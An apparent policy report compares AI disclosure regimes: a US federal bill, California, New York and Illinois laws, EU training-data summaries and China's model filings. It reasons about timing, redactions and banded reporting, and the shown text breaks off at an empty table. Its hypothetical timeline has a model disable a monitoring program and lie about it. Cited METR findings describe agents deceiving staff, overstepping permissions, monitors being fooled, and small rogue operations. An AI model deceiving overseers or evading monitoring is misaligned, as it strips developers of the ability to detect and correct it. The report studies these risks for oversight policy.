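The bill's duties also depend on spending. A developer counts as large if, over three years, it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This test would cover some well-funded laboratories that the states' revenue test misses. The biggest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would have to hire a licensed outside assessor. The assessor could examine unredacted records and would report on both internal use and released models to the Commerce Department at least every six months.

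According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one. The three state laws rely on fines and do not include this power. The bill would also block states from imposing their own rules of this kind, and the summary lists all three state laws as targets.

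The bill allows more secrecy than the state laws in one respect. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer that supplies a model under a confidentiality agreement, for security or national security reasons, can delay the public report until it releases the model more widely, but it must give the report to the Commerce Department by the day it supplies the model.

### One model from plan to release

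The invented company from the opening example, which has staff in all three states, now plans a bigger model. In this scenario, it also meets the federal bill's highest spending test and sends its internal-use summaries at the end of each quarter.

On January 11, 2027, its board approves a training run of 6 × 10^26 operations. Training begins on March 1, on 50,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second. The run passes 10^26 operations on March 24 and ends on July 18, after 139 days. The company tests the model for two weeks, and on August 2 its engineers start using it for their own work.

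On October 19 the model disables a monitoring program during an ordinary task and lies about it, which is serious enough to count as an incident under every law. On November 15 an intruder copies the weights, but nobody is hurt. On December 1 the company gives some banks and power companies access under a confidentiality agreement so they can look for flaws in their own systems. The company releases the model to everyone on January 10, 2028.

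| Date and event | 2023 order with the Commerce proposal, had they survived | The three state laws | FRONTIER Act, if it were in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 11: plan approved | In the first-quarter report | Nothing | Nothing |
| March 1: training begins | In the first-quarter report | Nothing | Nothing, unless the outside assessor reports on it |
| August 2: internal use begins | Test results in a later quarterly report | Confidential summary by September 30 | Confidential summary by September 30 |
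| October 19: model deceives its developers | No separate deadline | New York and Illinois by October 22, California by November 3 | By October 22 |
| November 15: theft of weights | No separate deadline | Nothing | By November 18 |
| December 1: access for banks and power companies | No separate deadline | Public report | Report to the Commerce Department only |
| January 10: general release | No separate deadline | Public report already out | Public report |

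If the company meant to sell the model in Europe, the European Commission would have known first, because the company's compute notice was due by January 25, more than ten months before any customer had access. The Commerce Department would have heard in the spring. The states first hear on September 30, when the company's engineers have been using the model for 59 days, and only if the company has made an assessment to summarize.

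Under the state laws, a rival that reads official documents learns about the model on December 1, because giving banks a model to use on their own systems is a deployment. This is true even if the contract is confidential, since the banks are third parties and aren't using the model mainly to evaluate it. Under the federal bill, the rival wouldn't learn about the model until January 10.

A competitor might get a hint earlier. If the company makes a material change to its published safety framework, California and New York require it to publish the new version within 30 days, with a justification. If it added strict new rules for internal models in July, a competitor could reasonably guess that it had built a model that needed them. The state reports due on January 1, 2028 might also mention the October incident, though without naming the company.

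The December step could interfere with a Trump administration policy. An order Trump signed in June 2026 encourages developers to give some operators of critical infrastructure early access to new models so that they can strengthen their defenses (Defense One, 2026). A developer that does this may have to publish its release report at the same time, which would alert competitors and hackers that the model exists. The delay in the federal bill would solve this problem, but a developer could also prolong the delay and earn money from a model for months without a public report, if it found enough customers willing to sign confidentiality agreements on security grounds.

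The June order would also give the federal government access to the model 30 days before those operators get it. In this example, that access would start on November 1, after the October incident. Defense One describes an earlier outline that asked for 90 days, but the White House dropped it after companies complained of overregulation. The order forbids agencies to turn the voluntary review into a licensing system.

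### Four months inside the company

Between August 2 and December 1, the company's own staff are the model's only regular users. If a law required reports only at release, the company would not have to report anything during this period, as if little could go wrong in it.

METR's May 2026 study of four AI companies is good evidence against that view. It found that AI agents were doing significant engineering work inside the companies. The agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when the work was easy to check. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish or appear to have finished.

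A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, to test whether a company would notice something worse. The researcher managed to disable or fool the monitoring software with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR concluded that the most advanced models would find it very difficult to evade such monitors, because they have to reason in words when a task is hard.

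The danger was therefore limited at the time. METR thought agents could plausibly start a small rogue operation but could not hide a large one from a company that was actively looking. It knew of no case of agents taking extreme steps to gain lasting power outside artificial tests. But it expected sturdier rogue operations to become much more plausible within months. A report at release would come too late to prevent one that began in August.

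METR concludes that regular checks of a whole company look much more promising than assessing one model on the day of its release. The quarterly summaries also come at regular intervals rather than at release, but they are much weaker evidence because the company writes them about itself.

Even a quarterly schedule can miss the period before release. If internal use is equally likely to begin on any day of the quarter and lasts D days, the chance that a summary falls due before release is D ÷ 91, up to a limit of 1. A developer that reports twice a year has half that chance, up to the same limit:

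| Time between internal use and release | Summary every three months | Summary every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 15% | 8% |
| 6 weeks | 46% | 23% |
| 3 months | 100% | 50% |
| 4 months | 100% | 66% |

With a gap of six weeks, more than half of all models would reach the public before the state received a summary covering them. Some gaps are longer. Kaplan's figures from early December 2026 included a model from August that Anthropic had still not released. But a company under pressure from a close rival would probably shorten the gap, so the summaries are most likely to arrive too late when competition is closest.

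Reporting would work better if it were due before a company starts to use a model, rather than on a calendar schedule. The company in the example has test results by the end of July and starts to use the model on August 2. A short confidential report before August 2 would include those results while the company could still change its plans. None of the laws or bills compared here requires such a report.

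### The case for early reports

Early reports matter most if somebody can act on them. Under the state laws, an official who read an alarming summary on September 30 could ask questions, warn other agencies and perhaps see that the company had broken its own framework, but could not order it to stop using the model. The federal bill would let the Secretary of Commerce give that order. The Trump administration has already intervened in one case, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking skills, according to the Congressional Research Service.

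Early notice also gives defenders time. The same report says that a review before release may uncover weaknesses sooner, though 30 days may be too short to find them. If a model can break into computer networks, a few extra weeks could let power companies repair the flaws it exploits before attackers have the same tool.

The earliest reports are of limited use for safety. In January the company has a budget and a schedule but no model to test. A regulator could use the notice to prepare, and later to check whether the promised tests took place, but it couldn't judge whether the model would be dangerous. Most of the useful evidence arrives between the end of training and the start of internal use.

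Regulators would also have to read everything developers send them. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A small state office that received plans, training updates and test results for 200 models might overlook an important one.

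### The case for late ones

The argument for waiting is that a rival can do less with late news. A competitor that learned of the company's plan in late January would have about ten months before the first customers got access, long enough to buy computing time and complete a 139-day training run of its own. If it learned on August 2, it would have 121 days. It couldn't train an equal model from scratch at the same speed, but it could rush out a model it had already trained, most easily by testing it less. If it learned on December 1, it could do almost nothing about this release.

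By this reasoning, public news that a developer is using a new model internally may be worse for safety than news that it plans to build one. A rival that learns of the plan has time to build something better, while one that learns later can do little except rush. This assumes that the rival has a nearly finished model, and very early notice may also set off a larger training run. Still, the reasoning suggests that a leak would do the most damage during the months of internal use, which is also when a regulator most needs information.

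The state laws deal with this by sending the early information only to officials. This works well against a rival that would race, but it doesn't shorten the detection lag for two companies that would like to pace each other.

It also depends on officials keeping secrets. California must limit access to people with a specific need to know. But the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target, and every additional office adds some risk. Suppose each office that holds a company's summaries has an independent 1% chance of leaking them in a given year. Only California's office receives them now, but New York's and Illinois's will too once their laws take effect in January 2027, which would raise the chance of at least one leak to 3%. The FRONTIER Act would replace those three with a single federal office, but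 it would also let any state attorney general opt in to receive the same reports. If all 50 did, the chance of at least one leak in a given year would be 40%.

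## Ranges, summaries and redactions

Confidential reports protect a company only while officials keep them secret. Lawmakers can instead make a report less precise, so that a competitor learns little from it. The EU asks for sizes in broad ranges. California lets companies black out passages, and it will publish combined figures for the whole industry. But a badly chosen range can alarm a competitor more often than exact figures would.

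### Three boxes for a training set

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires a public summary of training content, which companies write using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). For text, the company ticks one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The boundaries for images are 1 million and 1 billion, and those for audio and video are 10,000 and 1 million hours.

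The middle box for text covers a ten-thousandfold range, and the top box has no upper limit. A model trained on 29 trillion tokens falls in the same box as one trained on ten times as many. A rival that already assumes a leading company used more than 10 trillion tokens learns nothing when the company ticks the top box.

The Commission wanted to help copyright holders enforce their rights without exposing how companies choose and mix their data. The detail it requires therefore depends on the source. For each type of data, such as text or video, a company must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data it used. For content it licensed from rightsholders, it gives only the type. For websites it scraped itself, it must list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken.

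Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) show how much detail remains after summarizing.

| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | More than 1 billion | More than 1 billion |
| Audio and video | None | More than 1 million hours of each |
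| Newest data | July 2026 | August 6, 2026 |
| Placed on the EU market | July 23, 2026 | September 3, 2026 |
| Models that produced synthetic data | Include unnamed, unreleased Anthropic models | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed specialized models |
| List of domain names | None | None |

The size ranges don't distinguish the two models on text or images, but a rival can learn from the other rows. OpenAI's newest data dates from 28 days before the release, which suggests the finished model existed for four weeks at most before customers got it. A competitor deciding how long to test its own model would probably find this more useful than a token count. OpenAI also states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification of an earlier model, so the company must have trained a new one from scratch. Anthropic's entry on synthetic data confirms that the company had unreleased models good enough to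 help train a released one.

All of this becomes public only when the model goes on sale, or later. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated July 29, four days before the Commission could start imposing fines.

Companies have been vaguer than the form allows. The AI Accountability Lab reviewed the summaries in August 2026 and found that no company had listed the websites it crawled. OpenAI names categories such as "legal and government resources", and Anthropic says it used .com, .org and .net sites. In its evaluation of *Claude Opus 5*, the lab gave Anthropic's summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

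The form has room for much more detail. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) scored the five documents they could find in January 2026. The Swiss developers of the open model Apertus got 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4, which may not have been meant as an official summary, got 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had trained the model on public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws". The researchers found no documents from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI at that time.

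The EU's voluntary code of practice instead varies the precision according to who receives the information. The European Commission accepts the code as a way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. The model documentation form in the code's transparency chapter marks each item for the AI Office, for national authorities or for "downstream" companies that build products on the model. The authorities can ask for the number of parameters to two significant figures, while downstream companies get only a range. Developers don't have to publish the form. Varying the precision seems better than giving everyone the same vague answer, because a customer may also be a competitor, while the AI Office is not.

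### Blacked-out passages

California lets developers decide what to redact from their public documents, rather than setting ranges. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the full text for five years. It doesn't have to send the full text to the state, so unless officials ask for more, they see the same redacted version as rivals.

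A redaction also tells the reader that there was something to hide. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model can break into well-defended networks. If the developer redacts strong hacking results 80% of the time and weak ones 10% of the time, a redaction raises the rival's estimate to

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 77%.

The duty to explain the redaction makes this worse, since "removed to protect public safety" in a chapter on hacking is a strong hint. A developer can avoid giving the hint by always redacting its hacking results, strong or weak. That protects the secret well, but it also keeps weak results from the public.

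Anthropic's risk reports show how one company uses this kind of freedom. In one, Anthropic says it removes text that would help people misuse its models, or that is commercially sensitive "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". Anthropic lets its technical staff and some outside reviewers read the full version, and asks the reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate.

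According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 report disclosed that Model 2, an unreleased system, scored about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on the company's capability index, with wide error bars, but the report completely redacted one safety incident. Anthropic also published a review of the draft that it had asked Mythos 5 to write. The review ranked this incident among the most informative about alignment and argued that Anthropic could have included a more abstract account of it.

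Competitors learned roughly how far Anthropic's best internal model was ahead of its best known one, while the redaction hid an incident that outside safety researchers might have learned from. If the aim is to avoid provoking rivals, the company should have withheld the first and disclosed the second. It may have had good reasons for the redaction, but nobody outside can judge them. Even so, *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the same document, praises the company for revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it didn't have to disclose.

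### Where the boundaries fall

The idea of making reports less precise because of rivals is older than any of these laws. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) worried that AI companies would rush releases and cut back on safety if they saw the results of each other's dangerous-capability tests.

One suggested policy for sharing between developers would have companies report important alignment problems promptly, normally with only a general description of how they had trained the model. They would report dangerous capabilities only when a model passed certain thresholds, which "can be set high, to avoid sharing granular information", and would wait until deployment to share more.

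An example shows when this kind of coarse disclosure works. Suppose a developer leads a rival by between 0 and 12 months, and the rival considers every length in that range equally likely. The rival will cut its safety tests to speed up if it sees at least an even chance that the lead is 3 months or less.

Without a report, it puts that chance at 3 ÷ 12, or 25%, so it never accelerates. With exact reports, it accelerates whenever the lead is 3 months or less, which is 25% of the time.

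Suppose a regulator uses banded reporting and announces only whether the lead is above or below some boundary. If the boundary is 5 months, a report of "0 to 5" means there is a 60% chance (3 ÷ 5) that the lead is 3 months or less. The rival accelerates whenever it reads this report, which happens 42% of the time (5 ÷ 12). If the boundary is 8 months, a report of "0 to 8" means the chance is only 38% (3 ÷ 8), and "8 to 12" rules out a close race, so the rival never accelerates.

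| What the rival is told | Chance of a close race, if it hears the lower band | How often it accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | Never |
| The exact lead | – | 25% |
| 0–2 or 2–12 months | 100% | 17% |
| 0–5 or 5–12 months | 60% | 42% |
| 0–6 or 6–12 months | 50% | 50% |
| 0–8 or 8–12 months | 38% | Never |

With the boundary at 5 months, a rival that is 4 months behind gets the same report as one that is 1 month behind, and both accelerate. The rival 4 months behind would not have accelerated if it had seen an exact figure. With the boundary at 8 months, close rivals get the same report as a larger number of distant ones, so they can't tell that they are close.

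Where the boundaries fall matters more than how coarse the report is. A system with three bands (0–8, 8–10 and 10–12) never makes the rival accelerate, although it has more bands than the one split at 5. If the three bands were instead 0–4, 4–8 and 8–12, the rival would accelerate in a third of cases.

High thresholds of the kind Shevlane and colleagues propose work like the boundary at 2 months. They produce fewer alarming reports than exact figures do, but each of those reports is certain to cause alarm. This improves on exact figures, but by less than the boundary at 8 offers does.

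But the regulator has to know what chance of a close race would make a rival accelerate. If a one-in-three chance is enough, the 0–8 band becomes the worst choice in the table, because the rival accelerates in 67% of cases. A public report also has many readers, and a boundary that keeps one company from accelerating may lead another to accelerate.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, sets out the general theory of how far someone can influence a rational listener just by choosing in advance what to reveal. The main constraint is that the listener's possible beliefs after the report, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to the listener's original belief. In the example, the rival's estimates must average 25%. A regulator can prevent acceleration entirely by keeping every estimate below 50%. A careless regulator can also produce an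 estimate of exactly 50% half the time, which is the worst possible case and the one in the table's fifth row.

If the rival starts out pessimistic, secrecy no longer keeps it from accelerating. Suppose it believes that the lead is between 0 and 5 months, and so puts the chance of a close race at 60%. Without a report, it always accelerates. With exact reports, it accelerates in 60% of cases. With bands of 0–1.5 and 1.5–5 months, it accelerates in 30%, because the upper band implies only a 43% chance of a close race. A coarse report is therefore better here than either secrecy or an exact one. The United States was in roughly the pessimistic rival's position during the 1950s, when it overestimated the Soviet missile force.

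### Grades and leaderboards

Economists who study contests have compared exact, coarse and missing feedback, usually to find out which makes people work hardest.

In *Grading Exams: 100, 99, 98, … or A, B, C?* (2010), Pradeep Dubey and John Geanakoplos found that students who care mainly about their rank often work harder for broad grades than for exact marks. A strong student can beat a weak one on exact marks without much effort. But if the teacher gives only letters, the strong student has to work to be sure of an A, because just missing it means sharing a B with weaker students. An official label such as "frontier developer" might have the same effect on a company that wanted the prestige of being in the top group.

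In *Information feedback in a dynamic tournament* (2010), Masaki Aoyagi studies whether the organizer of a two-stage contest should tell the contestants the score halfway through. Contestants who know the score work hardest when it is close, as in Harris and Vickers's model, and less when one is far ahead. Those who don't know it choose a level of effort between the two. Whether revealing the score produces more effort on average depends on how quickly extra effort becomes burdensome.

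Suppose another unit of effort is worth 9 to a contestant when the race is close and 1 when it isn't, and that both cases are equally likely. If the cost of another unit is the square of the effort so far, contestants who know the score choose efforts of 3 and 1, which average 2. Those who don't know it use the average value, 5, and choose √5, or about 2.2, so withholding the score produces more effort. If the cost rises in proportion to effort, both policies produce an average effort of 5. If it rises more slowly than that, disclosing the score produces more effort.

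For an AI company, "effort" could mean cutting tests. Dropping the first few tests probably hurts the company little and dropping the last ones hurts it a lot, which fits the case where keeping the score secret produces more effort. Publishing the score would then reduce corner-cutting on average. But average corner-cutting is a poor guide to the risk, because with a published score the cuts would be deepest in close races. If danger grows with the cube of the cuts, the average danger is 14 with a published score and about 11 without one.

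Partial disclosure can also be the best policy for the organizer. In *Interim Performance Feedback in Multistage Tournaments* (2011), Maria Goltsman and Arijit Mukherjee study an employer with two workers competing for a promotion. The employer gets the most effort by revealing the interim results only when both workers have done badly. The workers then know they are level and compete hard. Otherwise, neither worker can tell whether they are ahead, behind or level. A regulator would want to avoid this design because it tells rivals when the race is close but not when one of them is far ahead.

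Evidence from real contests is mixed. In *Dynamic Tournament Design* (2021), Jorge Lemus and Guillermo Marshall used data from Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests with a live public leaderboard. They estimated how contestants decide whether to keep going, simulated the same contests without a leaderboard, and ran competitions among students. On average, a leaderboard improved the results, though it can discourage contestants who are behind.

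Telling workers how they rank can lower their performance. In *Rank Incentives* (2012), Iwan Barankay reports on a three-year trial with furniture salespeople who all knew their rank beforehand. When the company stopped telling some of them, those salespeople sold 11% more. But salespeople who learned their rank did better if they also learned what it took to reach the top 10%, 25% and 50%, which is a form of banding.

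Neither study provides much evidence about safety, because neither sofa salespeople nor Kaggle contestants can improve their results by endangering the public.

### Totals for a handful of companies

California's yearly report on dangerous AI incidents must be anonymized and aggregated, and it must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The state's attorney general must produce a similar report on what employees have disclosed.

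Aggregation hides individual contributions well when the group is large, as in a total for 5,000 hospitals. But California's law probably covers only five to eight companies, and each of them knows its own contribution. Suppose six companies are covered and the state reports two incidents. A company that reported one of them knows that the other came from one of its five competitors. If the state adds that the other incident involved an internal coding agent, and only two of those competitors are known to use such agents heavily, the company has about an even chance of guessing which one reported it.

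Some totals reveal how many incidents each company reported. If the state reports a total of zero, readers know that no company reported an incident. If the total equals one company's own count, that company knows that its competitors reported none.

Statistical agencies deal with this problem by withholding small numbers. The US agency that runs Medicare, for example, doesn't publish patient counts from 1 to 10. Under a similar rule, California could publish almost no figures other than zero.

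Rivals will learn little from these incidents that is useful in a race, mainly because of the delay in publishing them, which protects the companies more than anonymity does. An incident from January 2027 may not appear until a year later, when the model involved is probably out of date. Incidents also reveal fairly little about who is ahead.

### What regulators and the public lose

A range too wide for a rival to use may also be too wide for anyone else to use. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives an example. Anthropic had argued in February that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer they could choose was "<50% chance".

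METR pointed out that this could mean anything from 0 to 50%. For a danger this serious, the difference between 1% and 40% matters a great deal. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion only because it had other evidence, such as its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of such automation. It recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

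Even an exact total can mislead if the reader doesn't know what it covers. Anthropic told members of Congress that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three security incidents, or about one in 47,000. But if only 1,000 of those runs gave the model a realistic chance to cause an incident, the rate among them would be 3 in 1,000. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asked which period, models and types of evaluation the figure covered, and whether there had been any other incidents.

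Before California's law passed, legislators simplified the contents of the public reports and dropped a requirement to disclose testing, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Exact test methods would help a regulator compare two companies' safety claims, and a rival would learn relatively little from them about which company was ahead.

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even a full list of sources wouldn't explain the practices, standards and reasons behind a company's choices about training data, which people need to hold the company to account. Changing the width of the ranges can't fix this, because the form doesn't cover that information.

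The public also can't check a range without the figure behind it. If a company ticks "more than 10 trillion tokens" or a regulator announces "0 to 8 months", readers have to trust that somebody has seen the exact number. The European AI Office can demand such numbers from companies, but California's emergency office gets only what the developer puts in its summaries and incident reports, so the state may know little more than the public about the figures a developer leaves out.

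## China's algorithm registry and generative AI filings

Chinese officials test a generative AI model themselves before the public may use it, then publish little more than its name, its owner and a number. By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed this process, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Competitors can see from the list who may launch in China, sometimes before the launch, but they learn almost nothing about how good the models are.

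### Two procedures with one name

China has two procedures called *beian*, roughly "putting on record". The older is the algorithm registry, created by rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect on March 1, 2022. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, count it among the earliest experiments in regulating AI. It covers services such as news feeds and short-video apps if they have "public opinion properties" or could mobilize people. Within ten working days of launch, the company must report its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and its own safety assessment. Rules from January 2023 extended this duty to synthetic text, voices and images, and to companies that supply the technology to others, according to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026).

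The newer procedure, for generative AI, is hard to find in the law. Article 17 of the interim measures of August 2023 seems only to extend the old registry to chatbots and image generators and add a security assessment, but officials built a second, much tougher procedure alongside the registry. The pseudonymous writer Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers about the new procedure in 2024 for *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. They described a "dual registration system" in which the algorithm filing was largely a formality, while the large-model filing took several rounds of official testing. One of them said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

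If an app only calls a model that already has a filing, its owner can register the app with the local cyberspace office instead of submitting a safety assessment.

### Who has to file

The duty to file depends on who can use a service and what influence it might have, not on training compute. A startup must therefore file for a small public chatbot, but a company that trains a model with 10^27 operations need not file if only its own staff use it.

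The rules don't define "public opinion properties". The first draft of the 2023 measures would have required every provider to apply for a security assessment before serving the public, but the final text limits this to services that could influence opinion or mobilize people (Library of Congress, 2023). The change has probably made little difference. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) finds that officials apply the requirement to all public-facing AI services, including those from foreign developers.

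### From application to number

According to the Guangzhou city government's guide to the filings, a company gets a form from its provincial cyberspace office and tests its own model. It then submits a safety report, its user agreement, its privacy policy, the rules its data labelers followed, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

The company must also give officials two kinds of test accounts, one with its extra content filters and one without, which lets them see how much of the model's good behavior depends on the filters.

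The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If it isn't satisfied, the company changes the documents or the model and applies again. Once the office is satisfied, the national regulator repeats both checks before issuing a number.

The government has not published what its testers look for, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected the top priority to be politically sensitive or otherwise illegal content. The technical standard for the companies' own assessments also suggests a focus on such content. AGORA's English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, lists 29 types of risk under the heading of illegal and unhealthy information.

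Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to a license. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many firms merely had to register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan argued that regulators treated registration as licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Sheehan's view fits the evidence better. A company without a number may be unable to launch, and if it launches anyway, it risks a forced takedown or a fine. Some app stores also refuse new apps that have no number. But a company doesn't fail outright, because it can keep adjusting the model and trying again. Pi and colleagues also doubt that officials can fully verify such detailed submissions.

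### What officials publish and what they keep

| | Published | Kept by the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm registry | Algorithm name and type, company, product, main purpose, number | Full self-assessment, technical details, monthly active users |
| Generative AI filings | Model name, company, place, number | Safety report, training data details, labeling rules, blocked keywords, test questions |

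The fields in the second row come from DataGuidance's *China*, which describes the first national list, from April 2024. At least one later notice also included the date of a filing. Companies in the algorithm registry must also provide a plain-language account of how the algorithm works, but only in general terms.

Even the published part is awkward to use, because the regulator releases the algorithm registry in batches of Word documents that can't all be searched at once. *AI Model Registries* (2024) says that China designed its registry mainly to manage the effect of generative AI on public opinion, and that the registries governments had built by then didn't give even officials enough insight into capabilities or compute. Chinese officials learn more from the large-model filing because they can test the model, but the public list doesn't include their results.

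Every app that uses generative AI must display the name and number of the filed model behind it. This rule may be more useful to competitors than the lists, because a model developer can identify its rivals' customers by checking individual apps.

### How many services have filed

The number of filings is growing quickly:

| Date | Generative AI services filed | Apps registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
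| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| August 31, 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The 2025 totals are from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The 2024 row is those totals minus the 2025 additions. The August figures are from Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

The algorithm registry is much larger. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organizations in November 2025. Most of the entries were for generative AI, and 76% of the organizations had only one entry.

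Neither count measures how many serious competitors there are. Baidu filed its ERNIE model twice in the algorithm registry, once for its public app and once for business customers. Some companies may also file partly for the money, since Shenzhen has offered up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

China has changed its rules mostly by adding new ones. A national standard made the safety requirements more formal in 2025, and from September 1, 2025, companies had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata. Separate measures on services that imitate human interaction took effect in July 2026, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly report on AI. The first filings for AI that runs on a phone itself came in the same month. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a comprehensive AI law has been in the government's legislative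 plan since 2023 but has not been enacted. In July, China's main planning agency called for faster work on the law.

### Apple's filing

Apple's filing is the clearest example of one that became public before a launch. On July 15, 2026, the regulator published a list of seven services that run on phones, including Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features. *Apple Intelligence ofrecerá servicios de IA para móviles en China* (2026), a report on a Chinese state news site, gives the filing date as July 8 and names the Apple subsidiary in Shanghai that filed. The list also included services from Huawei, OPPO, Xiaomi and Samsung. An analyst quoted in the report warned that the filing didn't mean an immediate launch and that the launch date was still unknown.

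Apple began testing the features with developers in China on November 4, according to TechNode's *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (2026). That was 16 weeks after the list came out. China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026) puts the consumer launch a month after the developer test began. AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence gets registered for iPad, Mac use in China* (2026) reports that Apple had also filed for iPads and Macs by November 9.

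Other phone makers therefore had months of warning that Apple had cleared a major obstacle. They learned little about the product from the filing, and they already knew about Apple Intelligence because people in other countries were using it. The useful details came from company statements. An Alibaba spokesperson confirmed that Apple would use Alibaba's Qwen models, and in October Apple's Tim Cook said the first version would include translation and writing tools but not the AI version of Siri.

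### When a filing gives early warning

A filing gives a rival early warning only if the company waits longer to launch than the regulator waits to publish. The national notice of November 20 covered filings from September and October, so those filings were between 20 and 80 days old when it appeared. If companies filed at an even rate over the two months, the notice would come before the launch in these shares of cases:

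| Time between filing and launch | Notice comes before launch |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0% |
| 30 days | 16% |
| 60 days | 66% |
| More than 80 days | 100% |

A company racing its rivals will probably launch soon after approval, so the rivals will see the product before the notice. The companies with the most to hide can therefore give little warning.

Provincial announcements can provide information a little sooner than national ones. Shanghai announced 16 newly filed services on July 27 and another 17 on September 9, while the national notice for July and August didn't come out until September 14. The phone list came out faster than either, in one week.

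A Chinese rival that gets early warning can't rush out a new service in response, because that service has to pass the same review. This could weaken the reaction that the static race models predict, in which a developer cuts its safety tests when it learns that a rival is close. The Chinese rival could still skip any tests that officials don't check, and it may be able to put a better model into a service that already has a filing number.

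### Why the lists reveal little about capability

DeepSeek shows that the lists are a poor guide to capability. Pi and colleagues point out that the company first appeared in the algorithm registry in June 2024, seven months before the model that made it famous. The entry gave little warning of that model, because DeepSeek had already released others by then and nothing in the entry suggested that a later one would be exceptional. By November 2025 DeepSeek still had only two entries, far fewer than Tencent's 33 or the 14 from Xiaobing, a chatbot company that began at Microsoft.

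New versions of a model often seem to get no new entry. Companies must report changes to their filed information within ten working days. Chinese developers certainly updated more than one model in September and October 2026, but the regulator's notice for those months mentions only one changed filing among more than a thousand services.

Telecom records from October 2026 list the filing numbers of three models for Apple's new foldable phone, and the number for Qwen ends in 20230901, according to China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026). If those digits are a date, as they appear to be, a filing from September 2023 still covers a model family that Alibaba has greatly improved since. A rival would learn more about Alibaba's progress by trying the model or reading its public test scores.

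A missing entry is also weak evidence, because the regulator publishes only successful filings. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted about 305 models in China, of which only around 45% had completed a filing. The others might have still been under review, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have meant to offer them to the public.

### Models outside the system

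Article 2 of the measures exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer could therefore train the country's most capable model and use it to speed up its own research for a year without filing anything about it under these rules.

The requirements are less certain for models sold only to businesses. Some have to appear in the algorithm registry, where technical support for business customers makes up a fifth of the entries. Business-only models can often avoid the large-model filing, but Bit Wise reports hearing that officials interpret "public-facing" broadly and may include some business products. Bit Wise also suggests that the tougher review could lead companies to focus on business customers or launch abroad first. If a company launched abroad first, foreign rivals could test its model while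 Chinese officials were still reviewing it.

Compared with the compute-based laws, the Chinese filing gives officials a closer look at fewer stages of a model's life:

| | China's generative AI filing | EU notice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
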